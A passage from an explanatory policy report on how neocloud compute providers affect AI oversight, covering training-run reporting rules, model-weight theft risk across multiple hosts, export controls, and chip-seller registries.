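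Both bills are about foreign customers. Neither would require CoreWeave to tell the government when an American lab starts a large training run, which was the part of the 2024 proposal meant for AI safety.

The EU's AI Act puts that duty on the developer, which must notify the European Commission when it trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the old American threshold. Beam would probably exceed the EU threshold. The EU's energy rules, by contrast, apply to data centers of 500 kW or more, which includes anyone with four racks of GB300s. A regulator could use the reported figures to find large clusters, but they cover efficiency and waste heat, not who is training which models.

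### Model weights on several hosts

A lab that uses several providers also has to put its model weights on machines that other companies run. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model.

Providers usually protect the building, hardware and network, and leave passwords, software and staff access to the customer. Heim and colleagues judged that this division of work protects against most opportunistic attackers if both sides do their part, but is almost certainly inadequate against hackers working for a state. In 2024, the research institute RAND published a scale of five security levels for model weights, with the fifth meant to withstand the most capable states. Protection against opportunists corresponds to about the second level.

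A thief needs to succeed at only one host to steal a lab's model weights. If each host had a 2% chance of losing them in a given year, and the risks were independent, a lab with six hosts would face a risk of about 11%. Extra hosts therefore increase the risk of theft, even though they help when a site loses power. A lab can limit the damage by keeping its most capable unreleased model at one or two well-defended sites and sending only older models elsewhere.

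The risks aren't fully independent either. In July 2025 the security company Wiz disclosed a flaw in Nvidia software that many clouds use to run customers' programs on GPUs. A malicious customer could use it to break out of its own program and take control of the server, including other customers' models on it. Large labs usually rent whole servers, which protects them from this attack, but they still depend on each neocloud to install the fix.

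American regulators could require stronger security from any provider that hosts frontier training, much as the government uses FedRAMP to approve clouds that handle federal data. A company the size of CoreWeave could probably afford to comply. A neocloud with a single rented building would find it harder and might have to give up frontier customers.

Newer chips can also keep a customer's code and data encrypted during processing, so even the host can't read them. This would be useful to a lab renting from a rival, as Anthropic does from SpaceX. But it could make oversight harder, because the provider would know even less about what the customer is doing. Heim and colleagues hope the same hardware will eventually let a lab prove facts about a training run, such as which data it used, without revealing anything else. When they wrote, nobody had fully tested this use commercially.

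Export rules already assume that providers can track weights. Under the January rule, a company that rents out H200s in China must commit not to let weights trained on them go to undisclosed users without permission, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. But providers don't normally look at customers' files, so they probably wouldn't notice a transfer.

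### More suppliers, but still few labs

Neoclouds matter less for oversight if a government regulates the labs directly, because a handful of developers do most frontier training, however many landlords and chip owners they use. The Commerce Department has already tried this with Anthropic. IAPS reports that the department told the company by letter that it needed a licence to export its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to foreign nationals anywhere, and that Anthropic then shut off access to the models itself. The government didn't have to go through each of Anthropic's cloud providers, though IAPS doubts that the law the government used covers remote use.

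Regulating labs is weak oversight when the regulator mostly has to believe what they report. Providers' billing records offer an independent check, but they get harder to assemble as a lab spreads its work over more companies. Under Anthropic Direct, the lab leases its own chips, which could leave it holding most of the useful records about its own training. A sensible rule would require labs to report each large run and name every provider they used, and require those providers to confirm the chips and hours. Because there are so few labs, this wouldn't involve much paperwork.

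It would do little about a developer that avoids American and European regulators altogether. When a Chinese company rents compute in Southeast Asia, the US government can exert control only through the cloud provider and the chip seller, and each new neocloud in the region gives the company another provider to rent from.

The chip seller may be a better point of oversight than the cloud provider. Akimitsu's concentration index for cloud computing is 1,410, as if about seven companies shared the market equally, and neoclouds are likely to spread the business further. Advanced chip packaging scores 8,100, close to a monopoly, and most neoclouds buy from Nvidia. Heim and colleagues mention a registry in which companies would report each sale or transfer of advanced chips. Nvidia could supply much of that information, since it knows who bought its systems and often helped finance the buyers,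 but it would then be helping to police customers whose growth it depends on.
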